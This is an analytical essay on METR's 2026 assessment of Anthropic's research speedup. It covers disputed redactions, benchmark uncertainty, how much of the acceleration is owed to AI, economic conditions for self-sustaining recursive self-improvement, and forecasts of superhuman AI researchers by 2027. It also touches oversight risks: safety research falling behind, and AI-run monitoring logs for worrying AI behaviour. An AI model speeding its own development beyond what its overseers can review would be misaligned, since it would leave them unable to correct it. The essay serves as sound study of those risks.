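Until November 2026, most of what the public knew about the pace of research inside AI companies came from the companies. On November 5, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic broadly agrees, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can only roughly check the size of the acceleration and can hardly check its cause.

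### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided forecasts for a future model and measurements from two stages of training, pretraining (learning from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (practicing tasks by trial and error).

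METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic's records included the date each model became available to most employees. METR needed these dates to place unreleased models on a trend line, because those models have no public release date.

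METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units companies use to measure model use), which METR used mostly to analyze the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions, a risk that gives any evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill a reason to be gentle.

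Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's assessment therefore cannot show whether Anthropic is giving safety research enough compute to keep up with the faster pace.

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful, because faster research speeds up progress mainly through better algorithms. But publishing everything would not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several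 plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### How fast

Most of the METR team judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. In the earlier example, where effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow about 17-fold at 1.3 times the normal pace and 729-fold at three times.

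The main evidence METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way METR built the scale. When METR varied the scale's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

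The estimate can move that much because benchmarks show which of two models is better more reliably than they show how much better it is. For example, three models released a year apart might improve at a steady pace, scoring 130, 145 and 160. If the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty than the scale assumes, the third model's score might instead be 167.5, and progress would be one and a half times as fast in the second year as in the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, and both might predict their test results about equally well.

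Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative scales fit the data about as well as its main one. A figure of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. The index alone is therefore weak support for a doubling, and METR's judgment depends partly on evidence it could not publish. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the index is only the part of the case it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger.

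The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies' scores would then measure real ability poorly, and the estimate from Anthropic's models alone would be better.

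*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may instead optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index relative to Epoch AI's independent one. Secret tests could help decide between these explanations, because a model tuned to familiar benchmarks should do worse on an unfamiliar test than its index score predicts.

A slow stretch before late 2025 could also inflate the ratio, because it lowers the baseline and leaves room to catch up afterwards. For example, a company that normally gains 16 points a year might fall 3 points behind toward the end of a 19-month baseline period, which lowers its baseline pace to about 14 points a year. If it recovers those 3 points over the following year on top of its usual 16, it gains 19, and its progress seems about 35% faster although nothing about its research has changed.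 METR thinks Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, and lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

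### One jump or a lasting change

Much of the rise in the index since October 2025 came with Mythos Preview in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to Capybara, a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, the jump might be temporary, according to the essay, and later models might return to a slower pace.

A single jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a larger model permanently raises its scores by 6 points. A line fitted through that year's models, starting from the old trend, would rise by nearly 22 points a year, almost one and a half times the old pace, even though the company was improving at 15 points a year both before and after the jump. If a second year passed without another jump, the fitted pace would fall to about 1.3 times the old pace,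 whereas it would stay the same if the acceleration were lasting.

The best evidence therefore comes from the models that followed Mythos Preview. The public ones improved at about the old rate, as one would expect after a single jump, but Anthropic's newer unreleased models scored high enough to make a lasting change in the rate look more plausible. Those unreleased scores are the main thing that access to internal data added to the published estimate.

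A jump and an acceleration could both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous reader dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the data quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay thinks METR has ruled out a jump alone. On this reading, Anthropic is still improving much faster than before, but the speedup is smaller than the factor of 1.9.

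dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of them. dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretraining run. If so, the unreleased models provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests, and the later trend depends heavily on the few that have no public counterpart.

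### What else could have sped up progress

Because ideas get harder to find, ordinary growth in chips and staff may only keep progress steady. If progress has sped up, some input must have grown faster than it used to or become more useful.

METR was most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. Outsiders could not have settled this because they had no reliable estimates of the compute used for recent models. But the finding does not rule out growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli had argued that compute for research and development explains much of the acceleration. The public cannot check that claim without knowing how many chips Anthropic's researchers had each month.

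One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally and software supplies half of normal progress, the formulas used earlier imply that doubling the pace through hiring alone would take nine times as many researchers as the old hiring trend would have supplied. A 20% faster pace would take about twice as many. The real requirements would be higher, because adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones. Hiring could therefore explain part of the acceleration, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

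Better training methods are harder to separate from AI's contribution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models and reinforcement learning to April 2024, when the best score from any developer began rising 90% faster. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the progress since that change. Reinforcement learning can explain the later acceleration only if it brought a second improvement after October 2025, or if Anthropic benefited later than its rivals.

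Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning contributed to the recent speedup by making progress easier for a given amount of research effort. But if AI supplied most of the extra effort, this contribution was small. A method that makes progress easier should produce larger gains per experiment and help other developers once they adopt it. AI assistance should first show up as more or better experiments. METR saw data on reinforcement learning that might help separate these two causes, but it published no figures for how much AI had sped up each stage of training.

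A good training method could also be a result of AI assistance. If Claude helped a researcher test fifty variations of a method and one of them worked, listing the method and the AI as separate causes of progress would be misleading. To determine how much of the progress was due to AI, an investigator would have to estimate how long the researcher would have taken to find that variation without Claude.

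### Why METR guesses 80%

METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but described this as a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that the reasons for METR's judgment are redacted.

The published evidence makes only a partial case. METR had ruled out training compute, a major alternative explanation. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Staff also reported in the Slack polls that AI made them about twelve times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence. None of this leads to 80% in particular, but it supports a plausible account of how AI could speed up research, mostly by helping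 people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. This fits what Anthropic's leaders believed at the time. As late as February 2026, Amodei put the total speedup from AI at 15 to 20%, far too small to explain a doubled pace.

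These estimates are hard to reconcile with a pace that doubled in October 2025 and then stayed constant. If the pace was constant while AI went from contributing little of the acceleration to contributing most of it, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. They could have, because a burst of hiring or a move to larger models speeds up progress only for a while. But the pace may have risen throughout the year, from perhaps one and a half times the old rate to well over twice. A straight line fitted to that year would then show only the average pace, and the pace in October 2026 would be higher than 1.9 times the old rate. There are too few models to tell these cases apart.

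The 80% figure also has more than one meaning, because the causes of faster research multiply together. For example, AI might make a company's researchers three times as fast, and the company might also have 1.5 times as many researchers and twice as much experiment compute as past trends would have given it. Under the same assumptions as in the hiring example, software progress would then be three times as fast (the square root of 3 × 1.5 × 2), and the overall pace would double.

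Without AI, the pace at this company would have been 1.37 times normal, so removing AI would eliminate 63% of the acceleration. But with AI and none of the extra staff or chips, the pace would also have been 1.37 times normal, so AI alone produces only 37% of the acceleration. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because AI is more useful to a company with more researchers and chips. Without the extra staff and chips, AI would have had to make the researchers nine times as fast, instead of three, to double the pace.

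If METR's 80% is read as the share of the speedup that would vanish without AI, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times its old pace. Its actual pace would then be about 1.7 times the pace without AI, which matches the estimate by Lifland and colleagues. Anthropic's July threshold requires the actual pace to be at least double both the old pace and the pace without AI. METR's central figures put it close to double the old pace but short of double the pace without AI.

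Cotra nonetheless concludes from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. The estimates are uncertain enough that this could be right. For example, if progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it is about 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. An expected doubling also counts, so a small shortfall today would not matter much if the company expected AI to keep getting more useful.

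### Anthropic's test for a feedback loop

By contrast, Anthropic had earlier said it did not think AI had caused the jump in progress at Mythos Preview. Its test for a feedback loop, in the June system card for Fable 5, also showed no sign of compounding, because Mythos 5 had not pulled further ahead of the old trend line.

The test was reasonable but came too early to detect much. Even if Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of progress on the day it appeared, Mythos 5, which came two months later, would have gained only about 2.3 extra points, and the error bar on its score extended about four points in each direction. Only an acceleration far greater than a doubling would have stood out clearly.

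Anthropic must also have finished some of the work on Mythos 5 before Mythos Preview was available, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a new model affects later ones. Mythos 5 therefore provided little evidence either way about Mythos Preview's effect on research.

By October, researchers had used Mythos Preview for about six months, and METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. If the pace had doubled in April, the best model should by then have gained about 7 extra points, three times the difference that the June test could have shown. Repeating Anthropic's test now would be more informative, especially if the company measured the delay between giving staff a new model and seeing an effect on their results.

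A negative result would still be weak evidence about AI's total contribution. AI could have helped with Mythos Preview itself, before the period the test covers. It could also raise the pace once without starting a loop, if it took over a fixed part of the job, such as coding, and then got no better at the rest.

### Data that would make attribution checkable

Trend lines can show that progress has sped up, but explaining why requires regular data on what goes into the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and oversight. They think companies could relatively easily track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. Recording how researchers spend their time would take somewhat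 more effort.

| Measure | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Whether hiring grew faster than before | New hires may be more or less productive than earlier ones |
| Distribution of compute | How many chips go to experiments, training, and running AI assistants | Fewer but better-chosen experiments look like less research |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether the company is relying more on machines and less on staff | It also rises when chips become more expensive |
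| Researchers' use of time | Which parts of the job AI has taken over | People may spend the time saved on work of little value |
| Randomized comparisons of people with and without AI | How much AI speeds up particular tasks | Heavy users may refuse to work without AI |

Each of these measures could rise for reasons unrelated to automation, so Chan and colleagues recommend using them in combination. Suppose the capital share rises from 60% to 80%. The company may be replacing researchers with AI, or it may be giving the same researchers more chips for their experiments. The distribution of compute would show which, because if AI were replacing researchers, much of the extra spending would go to running AI models that do research.

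Data on how researchers spend their time would also improve the estimates. It could replace Kwa's assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. It could also help a company tell whether researchers still choose experiments and interpret results themselves or are handing that work to AI too.

These measures have to start early. A company that begins recording experiment compute in 2027 cannot use those records to explain what changed in October 2025 unless it can reconstruct the earlier figures from old logs. The baseline is easiest to record before AI does much of the work, but AI already does much of the work at the leading companies.

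Investigators could also use some of the data to answer the question that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues want companies to track automation separately in safety research and capabilities research. They worry that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If a company's capabilities researchers became four times as fast and its safety researchers only twice as fast, the average would hide the fact that safety research was falling behind.

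Companies would not have to publish everything. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They consider the distribution of compute and the capital share promising candidates for this. Researchers outside the companies could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and could build the software for tracking researchers' time. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but be less useful for attribution, because they could hide one company's acceleration.

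### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, called this information commercially sensitive and conceded that removing it made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI is accelerating the company's research but found the effect hard to quantify.

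This reason for secrecy is partly a safety argument. If the redacted material shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could speed up every developer, including those with weaker safeguards. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing material is dangerous to share rather than just commercially valuable. A description of a training method could help a rival a great deal, but it is less clear that a rough figure for Anthropic's headcount growth would.

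Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if there would otherwise be no assessment. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Brinsa is more concerned about the delay. If models help to build their successors, a company may have moved on to the next generation by the time outsiders learn what the last one did, and the outsiders would be reviewing decisions that nobody can reverse.

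On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White called METR's findings serious, broadly agreed with them, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

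Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee whose job is to examine the risks. Byrne, the committee's chair, also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

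The narrower request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given, because a committee that reads the evidence in private does not pass it to other developers, and Anthropic has already shown the material to METR. The evidence could still leak, and members of Parliament would probably need technical help to interpret data that METR's own staff found ambiguous. But these are better reasons to limit who reads the evidence and let independent experts assist them than to leave METR as the only outside organization able to judge whether the 80% is right.

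## Whether the speedup compounds, and how soon

A single lasting doubling in the pace of progress would halve the time available for safety work. That time would keep shrinking if faster research kept producing better AI researchers, which sped up research again. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that even a one-time doubling could bring AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking as early as 2028 or 2029, and that further doublings make 2027 increasingly plausible.

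Suppose a dangerous capability is eight years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles and then stays constant, the capability arrives in four years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it arrives in about 23 months.

The pace could also double and then fade, because as the easy ideas run out, AI has to help more and more to hold the new speed. So if Anthropic's pace stays doubled for a year without extra growth in staff or chips, AI's help must have kept growing. That would show that better models were feeding back into faster research, though perhaps not enough to make the pace rise further.

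### The feedback condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much feedback is needed for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

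Their basic condition can be written as

*G* = *r* × *m* > 1

Here *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, when both are growing steadily. Research effort includes people, AI researchers and experiments. If ideas quickly get harder to find, *r* is low. Better software makes better AI researchers, and the other factor, *m*, is how many times research effort doubles as a result of each doubling of software efficiency. When *G* is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency adds more than enough research effort to offset the rising difficulty of the next one.

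For example, suppose *r* is 1, so research effort has to double each time to keep software doubling at regular intervals. Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months, and that twice the effort halves the time a given improvement takes. If each doubling of software multiplies research effort by 2.5, the next doubling takes 2/2.5 as long, or 4.8 months. If it multiplies effort by only 1.6, the next doubling takes 7.5 months.

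These cases assume that experiments keep up with researchers. If the stock of chips is fixed, and researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally, making researchers 2.5 times as productive multiplies research effort by only 1.58, the square root of 2.5. The accelerating case then becomes a slowing one. Under these conditions, progress would speed up only if each doubling of software made researchers more than four times as productive.

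| What each doubling of software does | Research effort multiplied by | Months for the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and experiments together raise effort a lot | 2.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 | 20 |
| AI and experiments together raise effort a little | 1.6 | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7, 14.6 | 49 |
| Researchers become 2.5 times as productive, with fixed experiments | 1.58 | 6, 7.6, 9.6, 12.1, 15.4 | 51 |
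| Researchers become 2.5 times as productive, and the same chips run twice as many useful experiments | 2.24 | 6, 5.4, 4.8, 4.3, 3.8 | 24 |

The outcome in the last row is possible because better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many on the same chips, and progress speeds up again. They gain much less if they have to test ideas at nearly the size of the latest models, which keep growing.

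In the first row, the intervals shrink so fast that software would double infinitely many times within 30 months. This is impossible, so *r* or *m* must eventually fall. The condition shows whether progress is speeding up now, but not how long the acceleration will last.

A value of *G* below 1 can still bring a large speedup, because companies keep adding people and chips. Suppose *G* is 0.5. Each doubling of software that comes from this outside growth leads to enough extra research for half of another doubling, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total is 2 doublings, so software progress settles at twice the pace it would have without the feedback. In general, the pace is multiplied by 1/(1 − *G*), which is 10 when *G* is 0.9. A developer could therefore see its pace double, or even rise tenfold, while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

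### An estimate from July 2026

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, summarized the paper in July for METR (2026), where they work. They wrote that the evidence for the bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The paper's calibration puts current feedback below the line, though they call this estimate "very loose".

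The calibration uses three numbers. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Judging from past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. The third number is how much each extra point adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well. For research effort to double when software efficiency does, each point has to add at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate, Anthropic would have met the condition if adopting the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

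Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. They spread the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. At 9% a point, a doubling of software multiplies research effort by about 1.5 instead of the necessary 2. *G* is then 0.56, which would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback.

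Some corrections would lower the estimate. The fourfold answer was about Mythos Preview, which scored almost three points above Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own index. If the gap is similar on Epoch AI's index, the gain per point is closer to 8%. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, according to the paper. If researchers and experiments matter equally, even a true fourfold speedup only doubles research effort, and the gain falls to about 4% per point.

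Others would raise it. The 9% is an average over a period when AI went from helping little to helping a great deal. If the first eight points brought researchers to 1.5 times their normal productivity and the next eight brought them to 4 times, the later points added about 13% each. The value of *r* may also be higher. The paper cites one estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that all software improvements together make software ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still triples, *r* is 2.1 and each point has to add only about 7% for the acceleration to sustain itself, so 9% is enough.

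Depending on which reasonable inputs are used, the feedback may therefore be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining or too weak. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They think the strength of this feedback is arguably the most important thing to measure when judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Tracking it would require companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

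### When forecasters expect it

The most recent forecasts mostly extend current trends, and several give dates in 2027. On November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at almost all thinking. Because this forecast depends on compounding, a *G* below 1 would push the date back.

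In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's record of how much of its research Claude does. He expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This method does not depend on survey answers about productivity. But Claude was leading only 26% of the work in September 2026, and the remaining tasks may be harder than those it already does. Its share could rise quickly to 80% and then slow, leaving people as the bottleneck.

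Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the broadest set of forecasts on November 10. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They now all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

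| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Research judgment is hard to measure |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research AI does | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be the hardest |
| Extend the growth in speedup per index point | July or December 2027 | The date depends on when AI's help began |
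| Tom Davidson's simple model of compounding software progress | Some time in 2027 | It assumes that software progress sustains itself |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model had considered such a speedup very unlikely |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from the same company, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The February 2027 date comes from the most detailed method, but even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. The model may have the wrong structure, and selecting the few runs that match that speedup doesn't fix this. When the team also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, the date moved later, because the added requirement made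 AI's help seem to be growing less steeply.

The developers themselves expect somewhat later dates. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Clark's estimate predates the latest evidence of acceleration, and OpenAI's date is a goal that also helps to attract investors and staff. More recently, in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but it gave no date for full automation.

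### How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters may have underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, while METR's central figures imply about 1.7. But METR's estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is only 1.3 times its old level, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range.

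Greenblatt had become more skeptical of very short timelines during 2025. That August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break existing trends. His skepticism was reasonable at the time, because although task time horizons were growing somewhat faster than before, he had seen no very large jumps in progress that year.

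The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecast more than once. In December 2025, it released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, an estimate that now looks like the model's biggest mistake.

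By April 2026, models had improved at coding faster than the team expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so mainly because the trend in time horizons was faster and because Claude Opus 4.6's performance persuaded him that full automation would require a time horizon of one year, not three, at 80% reliability.

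In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtract one from the speedup, since a speedup of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the result takes to double. They preferred this to extrapolating time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation. Their dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole team expected one in 2027.

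Others had expected much slower acceleration. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler model with eight parameters. According to METR's summary, it predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. It is too early to judge that date. In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. That tripling has not happened, but a doubling by late 2026 makes it look considerably more likely.

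The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But METR's figures imply a speedup from AI that is five months ahead of the scenario.

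If both comparisons are right, models are less capable than the team imagined but help more with research. Linch suggests this may be because AI research is more like mathematics, where current models can solve hard problems, than like running a medium-sized internet business, which they cannot do by themselves. Alternatively, METR's estimate of the speedup could be too high.

The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecast dates by years in both directions within twelve months. The latest revision uses better evidence, but this record is a good reason to treat 2027 as one plausible date among several. Overseers should also prepare for the possibility that the forecast dates are too late.

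### The case for a slower course

A shortage of chips is probably the strongest reason to expect the acceleration to fade. If experiments strictly limit progress, making researchers faster soon stops helping, and *m* falls toward zero. Companies cannot free many chips for experiments by shortening final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, so moving all of that to experiments would have increased experiment compute by only a ninth.

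The data so far does not show how strongly compute limits the speedup. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Its two models gave conflicting answers. It is also not yet known whether researchers need larger experiments as training runs grow, which determines whether cheaper experiments help as much as in the last row of the table of cases. To learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

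Better algorithms may also need more training compute to be useful. The economists cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training had been about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If training compute stopped growing, the same research might improve models much less. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If chips became scarce, people and AI would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of them.

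More capable models also bring in more money, which companies can use to buy chips for the next models. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This revenue loop is slower than the software one because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centers. Data centers also face political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

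Long training runs slow the feedback too. A discovery may have to wait months for the next large run, and a new model cannot help researchers until training and testing are finished. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research. Research becomes eight times as fast in a year if a generation takes four months, but only 2.8 times as fast if it takes eight. The delay slows compounding but doesn't stop it. Companies can shorten the delay by giving an existing model further training or better tools, since researchers can use those improvements before the next large run.

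Research judgment could be a more lasting obstacle. If AI can write and run any experiment but cannot tell which ones matter, people will have to direct the work, and their attention will limit its pace. METR's findings at Anthropic and the TasteVal results, both described earlier, give this worry some support. One counterargument is that AI's judgment is improving too. In the median run that Lifland and colleagues kept from their model, AI's research judgment already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026. But that estimate was inferred from the speedup, so it can't confirm that judgment caused the speedup.

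AI may speed up some parts of model development but not others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". For example, suppose training costs come equally from two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls by 45%, so training is about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI made that process free, training would be only twice as efficient until someone improved the other one. Some programs also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

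The gains may stay mostly in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks. But much of AI research is easy to check, so feedback could become self-sustaining even if models improved slowly at medicine, business or politics. A superhuman AI researcher would then be less general than the superintelligence in Cotra's extrapolation. It could still be dangerous, because it could also be good at finding flaws in computer systems, which is easy to check too. It might also discover ways for models to learn from very few examples, which could speed up their progress in other fields.

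METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, Lorica reports, found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is stronger evidence than a general argument because METR had seen the company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR ruled out a chip shortage or only saw no sign of one yet.

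## What a developer does when the threshold is met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, days after warning that it might soon do so. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast makes sense for Anthropic, which had admitted in a filing a week earlier that it recognized a past acceleration only after it happened.

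When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in situations that are unlikely today. The policy also lists safety work the company plans to do and adds some duties to publish its reasoning and accept outside review. Anthropic slowed some of its work in late 2026 but presented those steps as voluntary.

### Commitments, plans and recommendations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has stricter written requirements. OpenAI must have strong security controls if a model reaches High in self-improvement, and if a model reaches Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But Critical means full automation or a fivefold pace of progress, so the halt would come much later than Anthropic's threshold.

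Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in December, has no such halt. For automated research, the company plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude;
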